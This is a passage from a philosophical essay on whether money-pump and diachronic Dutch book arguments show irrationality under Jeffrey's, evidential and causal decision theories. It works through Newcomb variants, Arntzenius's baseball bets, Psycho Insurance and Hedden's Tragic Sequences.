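Levy's objection is weaker if the cycle is in a ranking of propositions. Jeffrey's agent ranks all the propositions in the algebra at once, whether or not it can choose among them, so it has no separate ranking for each pair. It could correctly reply that "I take the clock when all three are available" is a more specific proposition than "I have the clock". But if it ranks the specific propositions in a circle, it ranks another option above whatever it chooses, and if it doesn't, it has a best choice. Levy's objection is therefore a better defence of a pattern of choices than of a circular ranking of the results the agent is actually choosing among.

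### Writing a tree in propositions

To know whether an agent without cyclic preferences can also lose in a sequence of choices, we need a way to apply desirability to the whole sequence. Rothfus notes in *The Logic of Planning* that decision theorists have mostly studied dynamic choice arguments within theories like Savage's and neglected Jeffrey's. He and Huttegger later worked out how to write a decision tree in propositions.

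Suppose the owner can sell her vase today, or wait for an expert to call it genuine or fake and then decide whether to sell. The decision tree has points where she chooses and points where she learns something. Huttegger and Rothfus assign each point a proposition that describes what she knows when she reaches it.

A plan specifies what she will do at every choice point she could reach by following it. She has five plans here. One is to sell today. The other four start with waiting and differ in whether she keeps or sells the vase after each verdict. One of these four is "I wait, and if the expert calls the vase genuine, I keep it, and if he calls it fake, I sell it."

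Huttegger and Rothfus build such propositions from the end of the tree backwards:

- At an end point, the plan is just the proposition that describes that end point.
- At a choice point, the plan is the proposition that she takes a certain step, together with a plan for what follows.
- At a point where she learns something, the plan is a conjunction of planning conditionals. Each says what she will do if she learns a certain thing, and there is one for everything she might learn there.

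Each plan is a proposition, so it has a desirability. A desirability maximiser chooses a plan that is at least as desirable as any other available at that point.

Dynamic consistency requires that if a plan is among the best at one point, the rest of it is among the best at any later point the agent can reach by following it. Wolfgang Schwarz expresses a similar idea by calling a plan rationally choosable if one could rationally choose it from all the possible plans, and rationally implementable if one could rationally take each of its steps when the time came. The principle is that every rationally choosable plan is rationally implementable.

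Huttegger and Rothfus don't require the converse, that a plan the agent could accept later must already be acceptable at the start. Suppose the diplomat who can't compare Lima with Oslo may take Lima now or wait and choose between Oslo and Lima minus 1. At the start, waiting and then taking Lima minus 1 is a bad plan, because she could take Lima instead. Once she has waited, Lima minus 1 may be acceptable, since she can't compare it with Oslo. Huttegger and Rothfus don't want to call her irrational for this.

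A dynamically inconsistent agent is an obvious target for exploitation. If it foresees that it will abandon its best plan, it may pay someone to bind it to that plan, even though it could have followed the plan for free.

### Why her own choices never change her mind

An agent's own choices never reverse its ranking of plans, according to a lemma that Huttegger and Rothfus take from a 2020 paper by Rothfus. If "I accept" is worth 4 and two plans that begin with accepting are worth 5 and 3, the plans will be worth 1 and −1 after the agent accepts, so their order stays the same.

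So Rabinowicz's persistent dealer can't exploit a desirability maximiser. His tree contains only choices, because the woman knows his offers in advance and learns nothing else on the way. An agent with a V would pick the plan with the most desirable end point and would never come to prefer a different continuation. If it preferred keeping the vase for free to having the vase with three fees paid, it would not end up with the latter. The dealer can exploit the woman only because her ranking is circular, so no V represents it.

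If a desirability maximiser does abandon its best plan, new information must be responsible.

### The baseball bets

Schwarz's blog post *Why ain'cha rich?* discusses a case by Arntzenius in which such information comes from a perfect predictor. An agent must bet on the Yankees or the Red Sox. The Yankees win 90 per cent of their games against the Red Sox, and the agent's choice of bet has no connection with who wins.

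| Bet | Yankees win (probability 0.9) | Red Sox win (probability 0.1) | Desirability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yankees | 1 | −2 | 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−2) = 0.7 |
| Red Sox | −1 | 2 | 0.9 × (−1) + 0.1 × 2 = −0.7 |

Before she bets, the predictor tells her whether she will win her bet, but not which team will win. If she is going to win, the Yankees bet pays 1 and the Red Sox bet pays 2. If she is going to lose, she loses 2 on the Yankees and 1 on the Red Sox. So after either message, "I bet on the Red Sox" is the better news by 1, and evidential decision theory recommends that bet. Causal decision theory recommends betting on the Yankees, because they are likely to win and her bet can't affect the game.

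Suppose she follows evidential decision theory and can pay the predictor, whose messages are always true, to keep quiet. She foresees that if she hears a message, she will bet on the Red Sox, which is worth −0.7 to her now. If she hears nothing, she will bet on the Yankees, which is worth 0.7. She would therefore pay up to 1.4 to avoid hearing the message.

Suppose the predictor charges her 1. She pays, bets on the Yankees and ends with 0 if they win or −3 if they lose. If she had listened for free and still bet on the Yankees, she would have ended with 1 or −2. She is 1 worse off whoever wins, even though she knew the whole tree. But her preferences aren't cyclic and violate none of Jeffrey's axioms.

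Arntzenius proposes a general explanation for losses like this, based on a principle called Weak Desire Reflection. Under this principle, if you only learn new evidence in the meantime, the desirability you expect an option to have later should equal its desirability now. To support the principle, he asks you to imagine a friend who shares your beliefs and values and then learns something more. The friend can't tell you what he learned but can advise you how to act. You should surely follow his advice, and your better-informed future self is in the same position as the friend.

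The woman violates this principle. She now gives winning a probability of 0.9 if she bets on the Yankees and 0.1 if she bets on the Red Sox. After she hears a message, she gives winning a probability of 1 for both bets or 0 for both. Suppose she now thinks she is equally likely to place either bet. Each message then has a probability of 0.5, since 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5. She therefore expects the desirability of the Yankees bet to change from 0.7 now to 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−2) = −0.5 after the message, and that of the Red Sox bet to change from −0.7 to 0.5.

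The problem can arise without a message about the future. Arntzenius gives a version of Newcomb's problem in which Mary can take box A alone or both boxes A and B. Box B contains $1. A predictor who is right 90 per cent of the time has put $10 in box A if he predicted that she would take only that box, and nothing if he predicted that she would take both. Taking only box A has an expected value of 0.9 × $10 = $9, and taking both has an expected value of 0.9 × $1 + 0.1 × $11 = $2. But once she sees what is in the boxes, taking both is better by $1 in either case. If she could look before choosing, and the predictor remained just as reliable, she would pay up to $7 not to look.

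Arif Ahmed defends evidential decision theory against the baseball case in his book *Evidence, Decision and Causality*, and has also replied to Arntzenius in a paper with Huw Price. The case seems to show that people who follow the theory can expect to win less than people who don't. According to Schwarz, Ahmed replies that what an agent can expect depends on its evidence at the time of choice. Once the woman has heard "you will win", she can expect to win whichever bet she makes, and the Red Sox bet pays more. The same reasoning applies if she hears that she will lose.

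Schwarz objects that Ahmed calculates these returns using probabilities conditional on each bet, as evidential decision theory does, so Ahmed's reply assumes the theory it is meant to support. Schwarz also doesn't think causal decision theorists can defend their theory just by pointing to their greater winnings. If a host served excellent food to one group of theorists and rotten food to the other, the difference wouldn't show whose theory was right, because the two groups would have had different options.

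Ahmed's reply concerns the bet she makes after hearing the message, but she pays the fee before hearing it. She can foresee then, on her own evidence, that listening will lead her to make a bet worth −0.7. The fee argument also compares two ways she herself could have placed the same bet on the same game, rather than comparing her with luckier people.

An evidential decision theorist could say instead that listening and then betting on the Yankees was never available to the woman who pays the predictor, because she knew that she wouldn't do it, so paying 1 to avoid a worse choice later was reasonable. But Levi could say the same on behalf of the woman with the vase, who knew that she wouldn't refuse all three offers. It is hard to see why this defence would excuse the woman who pays the predictor but not the one who pays the dealer.

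### Reading "if" as "not-X or Y"

One could also defend the evidential agent by arguing that we have ranked her plans wrongly. Logicians often read "if X, then Y" as "not-X or Y", which is true whenever X is false. On this reading, the plan "if I hear that I will win, I bet on the Yankees, and if I hear that I will lose, I bet on the Red Sox" is true in two kinds of case. Either she hears that she will win and bets on the Yankees, or she hears that she will lose and bets on the Red Sox. The Yankees win in both cases, so the plan amounts to the proposition that they win.

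The table gives all her plans for responding to the message, if she still thinks herself equally likely to place either bet.

| After "you will win" | After "you will lose" | What the plan amounts to | Desirability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yankees | Yankees | she bets on the Yankees | 0.7 |
| Yankees | Red Sox | the Yankees win | 0 |
| Red Sox | Yankees | the Red Sox win | 0 |
| Red Sox | Red Sox | she bets on the Red Sox | −0.7 |

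Her top-ranked plan is to bet on the Yankees after either message, but whichever message she hears, she then prefers to bet on the Red Sox, so she is dynamically inconsistent. Her case illustrates a general result that Huttegger and Rothfus cite from Rothfus's 2020 paper: desirability maximisers are not always dynamically consistent if planning conditionals mean "not-X or Y". Rothfus offered this result in response to Ahmed's argument that causal decision theory leads to dynamic inconsistency.

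A different guess about how she will bet wouldn't help. It could change the desirabilities of the two mixed plans, but betting on the Yankees throughout would still rank above betting on the Red Sox throughout. So the plan she ranks first always includes betting on the Yankees after at least one of the messages, and she will want to abandon it if she hears that message.

The two mixed plans also get odd values on this reading. If she were nearly certain that she would bet on the Red Sox, the plan to bet on them after "you will win" and on the Yankees after "you will lose" would be worth almost 2. This value would come from the news that the Red Sox win, which is excellent for someone who has bet on them, even though no way of responding to the message can help them win.

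Huttegger and Rothfus explain the general result in terms of disjunctions. "A or B" can be more desirable than "C or D" even if C is better than A and D is better than B. This happens when B is good and "A or B" is strong evidence for B, while "C or D" is strong evidence for C, which is less attractive than B. The archivist ranked "museum or no job" below "library or no job" for a similar reason.

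### Conditionals that keep plans stable

Huttegger and Rothfus propose reading planning conditionals as ordinary indicative conditionals. When the job-seeker with low self-esteem plans to decline the law firm's offer, she supposes that the firm does in fact make one, rather than asking what the world would be like if it did. Huttegger and Rothfus take two properties of such conditionals from Bradley's work.

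Under the *indicative property*, the agent ranks "if X, then Y" at least as high as "if X, then Z" exactly when it ranks "X and Y" at least as high as "X and Z".

By *additivity*, if X₁, X₂ and so on form a partition, the desirability of "if X₁, then Y₁; and if X₂, then Y₂; and so on" is the sum of the desirabilities of the separate conditionals. This assumes a scale on which the tautology has a desirability of 0.

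"Not-X or Y" doesn't have the indicative property. In the baseball case, winning with the Red Sox is better than winning with the Yankees, but "I don't win, or I bet on the Red Sox" has a desirability of about −0.82, while "I don't win, or I bet on the Yankees" has a desirability of about −0.11. She rarely wins with the Red Sox, so her chance of losing is 91 per cent given the Red Sox disjunction, compared with only 53 per cent given the Yankees one.

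Together, the two properties guarantee that desirability maximisers are dynamically consistent. Suppose an agent has a best plan to do Y if it learns X, but after learning X it would prefer to do Z.

1. Learning X subtracts V(X) from both "X and Y" and "X and Z". If the agent prefers Z after learning X, it must already rank "X and Z" above "X and Y".
2. By the indicative property, it therefore also ranks "if X, then Z" above "if X, then Y".
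3. By additivity, replacing "if X, then Y" with "if X, then Z" would make the whole plan more desirable.

The original plan was therefore not the best, which contradicts the assumption. So neither new information nor, by the lemma, the agent's own choices can turn it against the rest of its best plan. This result requires both properties.

Huttegger and Rothfus also prove a partial converse for a stronger requirement called preference stability, which applies to every pair of plans, not only to the best plan. If the agent ranks one plan at least as high as another, and both lead to the same later point, then at that point it must still rank the rest of the first plan at least as high as the rest of the second. Huttegger and Rothfus suggest that a rational agent that failed to carry out its best plan should at least keep its preferences among the others.

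Suppose an agent violates half of the indicative property by ranking "if X, then Y" at least as high as "if X, then Z", but "X and Z" above "X and Y". The agent faces a decision tree in which it will learn whether X is true and, if it is, must choose between Y and Z. At first it likes the plan to do Y at least as much as the plan to do Z, but if it learns X, it prefers Z. So preference stability requires the half of the indicative property on which preferences between conditionals imply the corresponding preferences between conjunctions.

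Bradley (2022), in *Attitudes, deliberation and decisions*, welcomes these results and describes the properties of his conditionals as necessary for preference stability. But the proof doesn't show that stability requires additivity or the other half of the indicative property.

### The better plan that is worse news

The two properties do stop the woman from changing her mind about her bet. Whether she wins or loses her bet, she is better off having bet on the Red Sox than on the Yankees. By the indicative property, she therefore prefers betting on the Red Sox in each conditional. By additivity, her best plan once she has decided to listen is to bet on them whatever she hears. She will carry out this plan and lose 0.7 on average.

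One simple method for valuing plans, which satisfies both properties, is to multiply the probability of each message by the conditional desirability of her planned bet given that message, and add the results. (Bradley suggests that causal decision theorists could similarly value a plan by averaging the causal expected utilities of its possible actions, weighted by the probability that she will need to perform each.) If she is equally likely to hear either message, the plan to bet on the Red Sox throughout is worth 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × (−1) = 0.5, and the plan to bet on the Yankees throughout is worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−2) = −0.5. These values equal the desirabilities that she expected the two bets to have after the message. Her present ranking of plans now matches her later preferences, but it no longer matches her present ranking of the bets, which are still worth 0.7 for the Yankees and −0.7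 for the Red Sox.

This is hard to reconcile with Jeffrey's idea that a proposition's desirability is an average over the ways it could be true. If she plans to bet on the Yankees whatever she hears, and follows the plan, she gets 1 if they win and −2 if they lose. The plan can be worth −0.5 only if the Yankees have an even chance of winning given that she has this plan. But her plan has no connection with the game, so their chance of winning should still be 0.9.

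Other ways of assigning numbers face the same difficulty. Let p be the probability that the Yankees win given that she plans to bet on them throughout, and let r be the probability that they win given that she plans to bet on the Red Sox throughout. The Yankees plan is worth p − 2(1 − p) = 3p − 2, and the Red Sox plan is worth −r + 2(1 − r) = 2 − 3r. The Red Sox plan is worth more only if p + r is less than 4/3. If her plans are not evidence about who will win, p and r are both 0.9 and add up to 1.8.

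So if a planning conditional describes how she would actually respond to a message, it can't have both properties in this case unless she treats her own plan as evidence about the game. Huttegger and Rothfus's theorem is still correct, because it assumes that planning conditionals have both properties. But the baseball case is a reason to doubt that they always do.

She still pays the fee under the new reading. Suppose again that the predictor will keep quiet for a fee of 1, and that she is nearly certain she would bet on the Red Sox if she listened. She then gives "you will win" a probability of about 0.1.

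| Plan | If the Yankees win | If the Red Sox win | Value using planning conditionals |
|---|---|---|---|
| pay 1, hear nothing and bet on the Yankees | 0 | −3 | −0.3 |
| listen and bet on the Red Sox whatever she hears | −1 | 2 | about −0.7 |
| listen and bet on the Yankees whatever she hears | 1 | −2 | about −1.7 |

She ranks paying highest, and after paying she is still happy to bet on the Yankees. She is dynamically consistent at every step, yet listening and betting on the Yankees would have left her 1 better off whoever won. She ranks that plan last because she expects to hear that she will lose, but she expects this only because she expects to bet on the Red Sox. If she followed the plan, she would probably hear that she was going to win.

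The conflict disappears if the probability of each message is the same whatever plan she follows. Weighting her planned bets by the probabilities of the messages then gives the ordinary average over the plan's possible outcomes. The two properties therefore hold, and her present ranking agrees with the one she expects to have later. This is normally true of the owner waiting for an expert's verdict on her vase, because her plan to sell or keep it is no evidence about whether it is genuine. An exploiter who wants to exploit an agent's cyclic preferences, and not its evidential choice rule, should therefore use trees in which the agent's plans are no evidence about what it will learn.

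## Judging a loss when the theory has no counterfactuals

The vase owner pays three fees to get her vase back. If she had refused every offer, she would still have had the vase and all her money. This is a claim about something she didn't do, but in Jeffrey's theory, the desirability of "I refuse every offer" depends on what refusing would indicate, not on what it would have caused.

For the vase owner, the difference between what refusing indicates and what it would have produced doesn't matter. In every world where she refuses all the offers, she has the vase and has paid nothing, so refusing indicates this result and would also have produced it. The two can differ if her choice is evidence about something she cares about but can't affect because it is already settled.

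### Newcomb's problem as a trade

In Newcomb's problem, a clear box contains $1,000 and a closed box contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. An agent may take both boxes or only the closed one. A reliable predictor has already put the million in the closed box if he expected the agent to take only that box, and has left it empty otherwise. Evidential decision theory recommends taking only the closed box, since that choice is strong evidence that the million is there. Causal decision theory recommends taking both, since the choice can't change what is in the closed box and the clear box adds $1,000 either way. Weirich (2015), in a review of *Evidence, Decision and Causality*, describes the dispute as being about whether rational choice aims for good effects or good news.

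A small change turns Newcomb's problem into an exploiter's offer. Suppose a woman already owns both boxes, and a collector asks her to give him the $1,000 from the open box in return for nothing. The predictor, who is right 99 per cent of the time, put $1 million in the closed box only if he expected her to pay the collector.

| | Closed box full | Closed box empty | Desirability |
|---|---|---|---|
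| She pays the collector | $1,000,000 | $0 | $990,000 |
| She refuses | $1,001,000 | $1,000 | $11,000 |

If she follows evidential decision theory, she pays. Whatever the closed box contains, she would have had $1,000 more if she had refused, so on the counterfactual reading she gave away money she could have kept. But by her own desirabilities, refusing was much worse than paying, because if she refuses, the closed box is almost certainly empty and she has only $1,000.

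Demski's definition of regret could support either verdict. If paying changes only how much money she has, the definition holds the contents of the box fixed, and she regrets paying. If "I pay" is a new proposition, the definition compares her result with everything she might have had by refusing. She probably has the million, which is better than $1,000, so she doesn't regret paying.

The collector's profit therefore isn't enough to show that she was irrational. She can admit that she would have been richer if she had refused, but deny that this is the right comparison. A causal decision theorist who lost money in a similar way couldn't give this answer, because he thinks people should compare their options by what each would bring about.

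### Causal decision theory with propositions

Causal decision theorists can also take propositions as the objects of preference. Schwarz, in *More on dynamic consistency in CDT*, treats plans as propositions and assumes that the causal expected utility of an act A has the form

U(A) = the sum, over all worlds w, of V(w) × (the probability of w on the supposition that A).

Jeffrey's formula is the same except that it uses the probability of w given A. When the woman supposes that she refuses, she keeps her opinion about the closed box and asks what would follow, whereas conditioning on refusing makes her nearly certain that the box is empty. If she now thinks the box is equally likely to be full or empty, the causal expected utility is $500,000 for paying and $501,000 for refusing.

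Two agents could agree about the value of every world, have the same probabilities and rank every proposition by the same V, yet only the one who follows evidential decision theory would pay the collector. A money pump that uses propositions tests a ranking together with a rule for choosing, so when it produces a loss, one has to work out whether the ranking or the rule is at fault.

### Pressing the button and betting

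Ahmed defends the evidential rule. He opens the preface to *Evidence, Decision and Causality* with "Causality is a pointless superstition", then explains that the book argues only that it is pointless. He bases one of his cases against causal decision theory on Andy Egan's Psycho Button, in which a man can press a button that kills all psychopaths. The man would like a world without them, but he believes that only a psychopath would press the button, and he doesn't want to die. Pressing seems a good idea to him while he is confident that he won't do it, but a terrible one as he becomes confident that he will.

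Schwarz's *A dutch book against CDT?* sets out Ahmed's version, Psycho Insurance. A woman can press a button or leave it alone, and a predictor in whom she is very confident has predicted which she will do. Pressing costs her $1 if he expected her to press and gains her $1 if he expected her not to. After she has chosen, but before she learns the result, she can bet that the prediction was accurate. The bet pays her $0.50 if it was and costs her $1.50 if it wasn't.

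| What she does | He expected her to press | He expected her not to press |
|---|---|---|
| presses and bets | −$0.50 | −$0.50 |
| presses and doesn't bet | −$1 | $1 |
| doesn't press but bets | −$1.50 | $0.50 |
| does neither | $0 | $0 |

If she presses the button and bets, she loses $0.50 whether she gains or loses on the button, because the bet more than cancels the gain or only partly makes up for the loss. She would have lost nothing by doing neither.

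Evidential decision theory recommends not pressing and then betting, which almost certainly gains her $0.50. Causal decision theory may lead her to the sure loss if she applies it one stage at a time. At the second stage, she is confident that the prediction was accurate, so she bets. At the first stage, she foresees that she will bet. Let p be her probability that the predictor expected her to press. Pressing is worth −0.50, and not pressing is worth −1.50p + 0.50(1 − p) = 0.50 − 2p, so pressing is better whenever p is greater than 0.5. If she starts out fairly confident that he expected her to press, she therefore presses, bets and loses $0.50.

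The two readings of "could have kept" agree about this loss. Doing neither yields $0 whatever the predictor expected, so it makes no difference whether we hold his prediction fixed or treat her choice as evidence about it. Ahmed calls the case a diachronic Dutch book against causal decision theory.

### Schwarz's defence

Schwarz replies that her probability should not stay above 0.5 while she deliberates. If she concludes that she shouldn't press, she will become confident that she won't, and therefore that the predictor didn't expect her to. Schwarz looks for stable states of mind, meaning those in which an agent sees no better option, and there appear to be three.

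| Her state of mind | What she expects | What she thinks the alternative would give her |
|---|---|---|
| decided to press | −$0.50 | about −$1.50 from not pressing |
| decided not to press | about $0.50 | about −$0.50 from pressing |
| evenly undecided | $0 on average | −$0.50 on average from choosing either |

Schwarz favours a form of causal decision theory that tells an agent to settle on the best stable state. The woman then doesn't press the button, bets, and probably gains $0.50, just as an evidential agent would. A more permissive form allows any stable state and seems to allow her to press it.

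Schwarz's theory agrees with evidential decision theory here because it also uses news value, though only to choose among stable states. In *More on dynamic consistency in CDT*, he explains that one stable state can be better than another because it is better news about the options the predictor has given the agent. On his theory, the owner of the two boxes should still refuse the collector, because paying him is never stable.

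Schwarz also doubts that deciding to press is stable. Suppose the woman is certain that she will press and that the predictor expected it. In the table, if she didn't press, she would still bet on the prediction and lose $1.50. But if she would still believe that the predictor expected her to press, she would know that he had been wrong, and she wouldn't bet. She would end up with $0, which is better than the −$0.50 from pressing, so even under the permissive theory she shouldn't press.

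Schwarz compares her to someone in Newcomb's problem who takes both boxes and is sure that the closed one is empty. He thinks it defensible, though not obvious, that if that person had taken only the closed box, she would have known it was empty rather than expected to find a million in it.

Whether causal decision theory permits the sure loss thus depends on what an agent would have believed if she had chosen differently. Jeffrey's theory has no counterfactuals, so it can't be used to settle that. It uses only what is probable given that she doesn't press. Given that, the predictor probably expected her not to press, and she will probably bet and win.

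### Paying to change boxes

Other sequences are harder for causal decision theorists to explain away. In a comment on *More on dynamic consistency in CDT*, Gallow describes one that looks much more like a money pump. An agent picks box A, B or C. She may then keep it or pay $60 to exchange A for B, B for C, or C for A. A predictor she trusts completely has foreseen which box she will end up with. He put nothing in that box, $100 in the next box in the cycle, and a demand for $100 in the remaining one.

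Suppose she has picked A. If the predictor expected her to keep it, B contains $100, so exchanging A for B would leave her with $40 instead of nothing. If he expected her to exchange it, A contains the bill and B is empty, so exchanging would cost her $60, while keeping A would cost her $100. Exchanging leaves her $40 better off in either case, so according to causal decision theory, she should pay to exchange. The same reasoning applies if she picked B or C.

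She ends up with an empty box and $60 less, though she could have picked that box at the start and kept it. Her preferences about money contain no cycle, but she pays to exchange A for B, B for C or C for A as if they did. An evidential agent keeps whichever box it picks, because it would get $0 by keeping the box and lose $60 by exchanging it.

Choosing the best stable state does not help here, because keeping the box is never stable. Schwarz replies that if the agent picks the first box while still undecided, and the predictor can't foresee how this turns out, she should regard all three predictions as equally likely and keep her box. But he accepts that she has to exchange it if the predictor can foresee this, and he calls the case "still worrying".

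*Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer 2021) also describes a diachronic Dutch book against causal decision theory. Schwarz gives the rules in *More troublesome sequential choices*. An agent can pay $0.20 to avoid a later offer. If she doesn't pay, she may buy one of two boxes for $1, or neither. A predictor has put $3 in each box that he expected her not to buy.

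Suppose he is right three times out of four. When the offer comes, there must be at least one box that the agent thinks he is at most 50 per cent likely to have expected her to buy. She therefore thinks that box is at least 50 per cent likely to contain $3. It is worth at least $1.50 − $1 = $0.50 to her, so causal decision theory tells her to buy. But the box she buys has only a 25 per cent chance of containing $3, so she can expect to lose $0.25. She foresees this at the start and pays $0.20 to avoid the offer, though she could have kept the $0.20 by refusing to pay and then buying nothing.

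She can't settle on buying nothing, because if she were confident of doing that, she would expect to find $3 in both boxes. Causal decision theorists disagree about how to handle choices that undermine themselves in this way. Solomon's *Risk averse Causalists aren't so easily frustrated* calls this an open problem and argues that risk aversion explains some of the cases, including Spencer's two-stage case.

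### The best plan and the best single steps

Ahmed uses another case to question the principle behind taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem. By this principle, you shouldn't choose an act if you know that some particular alternative would leave you better off. Schwarz's *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory (EDC, ch.s 7 and 8)* discusses Ahmed's claim that whatever supports the principle for single acts also supports it for sequences of acts. Critics apply the principle to a sequence when they say that the vase owner could have kept her vase for free.

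In Newcomb Insurance, the clear box is empty, and the closed box contains $100 if the predictor expected the agent to take only that box. After choosing, the agent has to bet on whether the prediction was accurate. A bet that it was accurate wins $25 or loses $75, and a bet that it was inaccurate wins $75 or loses $25.

| Plan | He expected one box | He expected two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| one box, bet "accurate" | $125 | −$75 |
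| one box, bet "inaccurate" | $75 | $75 |
| two boxes, bet "accurate" | $25 | $25 |
| two boxes, bet "inaccurate" | $175 | −$25 |

The agent trusts the predictor, so at the second stage she bets "accurate". Causal decision theory then seems to allow her to take either one box or two. But whichever she does, doing the other and betting "inaccurate" would have earned her $50 more, regardless of what the predictor expected. So following causal decision theory at each stage always results in a plan that another plan would have beaten. Ahmed concludes that nothing supports the original principle.

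An evidential agent takes one box and bets "accurate" because that plan almost certainly pays $125. On the counterfactual reading, it too could have had $50 more, but it never accepted the principle.

Schwarz replies that the agent controls only her present choice. To get the extra $50, she would have to change both her choice of boxes and her bet, and at each stage she can change only one. He compares her with a player in a Prisoner's Dilemma, where each of two people does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both would do better if both cooperated. A player who defects still makes the best of her own situation. In Schwarz's view, the agent should treat her later choices like those of a partner.

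If this reply is correct, many other agents can use it too. The vase owner facing the persistent dealer can say that at no point could she refuse all three offers with a single choice, much as Levi argued on her behalf. Schwarz accepts that the situation changes if an agent makes both choices at once, since she then controls the whole plan.

Choosing a whole plan can even leave the agent worse off. In another version of the case, she can toss a coin to decide how many boxes to take, and the predictor can't foresee how it lands. If she could choose a whole plan, the only stable one would be to toss the coin and bet "inaccurate". The closed box would then be as likely to be full as empty, and the plan would pay $75 on average. If she makes the choices separately, then according to Schwarz's theory she should take one box and bet "accurate", which pays $125.

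Whether the box is full or empty, the coin plan is at least as good as the other plan. If the box is full, both plans pay $125 on average, and if it is empty, the coin plan pays $25 on average while the other loses $75. The coin plan is worse only as news, because an agent who can choose it is more likely to face an empty box. So Schwarz advises her not to use a power to bind her later choices, though such a power would have saved the vase owner three fees.

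### News and choiceworthiness

As Huttegger and Rothfus explain, many causal decision theorists accept Jeffrey's V as the correct measure of desirability, or news value, but deny that people should use it to choose. On this view, "I pay the collector" is better news than "I refuse", but refusing is more choiceworthy.

Such an agent has one ranking by desirability, or news value, and another by choiceworthiness, and only the second guides her trades. If she pays $60 to exchange an empty box, her desirabilities aren't at fault, since they rank keeping the box above exchanging it. To show that her desirability ranking is irrational, an exploiter must find a situation in which the agent would trade according to it.

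The best candidates are situations in which the agent's choices are evidence only about things they affect. In these situations, she has the same probabilities whether she supposes that she accepts an offer or learns that she does. If she has a desirability function V, her causal expected utilities will therefore match her desirabilities. An agent with cyclic preferences has no V. But she also lacks the usual reason to rank the end points differently as news and as things to choose, so the exploiter can fairly assume that she chooses between them as she ranks them. If she then pays to get back what she had, neither causal nor evidential decision theorists can blame the loss on the other side's rule.

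Huttegger and Rothfus think that an agent's ranking of plans should be stable even if V measures only news. They regard her as irrational if she reverses the ranking without learning something that the plans didn't already take into account, even if she never acts on the reversal. This argument doesn't need an exploiter, but it supports only stability, and an agent could be stable while ranking three plans in the same circle every day.

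### Whether a foreseeable loss shows irrationality

All of these cases assume that foreseeably losing over time counts against an agent. Hedden rejects this in *Consistency in Choice and Credence* (2012). He calls a series of actions a Tragic Sequence if at every moment the agent prefers some other series it could perform. His money pump is Dougherty's, with three pies instead of three pints of ice cream and a fee of 10 cents for each exchange. The owner prefers to make each exchange when it comes, but would rather make none than all three.

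Hedden looks for an argument that the agent's preferences are irrational. The best one he finds is that they prevent her from doing everything she ought to do. Given those preferences, she ought to accept each exchange but ought not to accept all three, and rational preferences should never put anyone in that position.

He answers that "ought" applies only to options, and that accepting all three exchanges is not an option. His argument starts from the fact that theories like Jeffrey's assign values to propositions no one can choose. "Someone discovered a cure for cancer two weeks ago" has a very high expected utility, but there is no sense in which anyone ought to bring it about now. A theory of choice therefore needs a way to pick out the propositions that are options.

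Hedden argues that an option must be something the agent can do and believes is completely under its control, and that an agent's options must depend only on its present beliefs and desires. A hiker who could ford a swollen creek, but seriously doubts it, isn't irrational for looking for another crossing. Hedden concludes that only decisions the agent can make at that moment satisfy these conditions. The pie owner's options may therefore include "I decide now to refuse all three exchanges", but not "I refuse all three exchanges".

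If she believes that she would carry out a decision to refuse all three exchanges, she ought to make that decision, and deciding only about the first is irrational. If she doesn't believe this, she may make the best decision available each time and still lose 30 cents. Hedden, like Schwarz, compares the agent at different times to the players in a Prisoner's Dilemma. No one concludes from the players' poor result that either of them has irrational preferences.

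Some of his other examples make it hard to infer irrationality from loss alone. Derek Parfit imagined a Russian nobleman who is a fervent leftist at 20 and knows that he will be a fervent rightist by middle age. At 20 he can sign a contract to give $50,000 of a future inheritance to left-wing causes, and at 60 he can give $50,000 to right-wing ones. He does both, and the donations cancel out, though at both ages he would have preferred to keep the money. In another case, Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many slices and offers them one at a time. Anyone who eats infinitely many slices goes to hell. Eating one more slice never changes whether the total is finite or infinite, so someone who likes apples has a good reason to eat each slice, and ends up in hell by eating them all.

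A defender of money pumps could reply that these cases involve changing desires or infinitely many choices, while the vase owner's case involves neither. That difference is relevant, but the defender still has to explain why it matters, and pointing to the loss doesn't explain it.

Hedden doesn't conclude that cyclic preferences are rational. He sketches an argument, loosely inspired by Niko Kolodny, that reasons support a preference for A over B only if there is more reason to desire A than B. Because "more" is transitive, reasons can't support every preference in a cycle. This argument requires no trades, so it would also apply to the person who prefers sun to rain, rain to snow, and snow to sun. But someone who thinks that different considerations matter in different comparisons may deny that there is a single amount of reason to desire each thing.

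Huttegger and Rothfus note Hedden's view and reply, crediting a reviewer, that even if rationality doesn't require people to avoid dynamic Dutch books, people may have good practical grounds for arranging their attitudes to avoid them. Hedden could accept this, since he allows that it may be rational to want to get rid of a harmful attitude even when the attitude is rational. He points out that an inflated view of one's talents can make one happier and more successful, but that this doesn't make an accurate view irrational.

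The practical reply also depends on how likely the loss is. Gustafsson's arguments require only a possible exploiter, but an agent loses money only if she meets an actual one. She has a good practical reason to change her preferences, or to learn to stick to a decision, if she expects to meet the persistent dealer, but no such reason if she is sure she never will.
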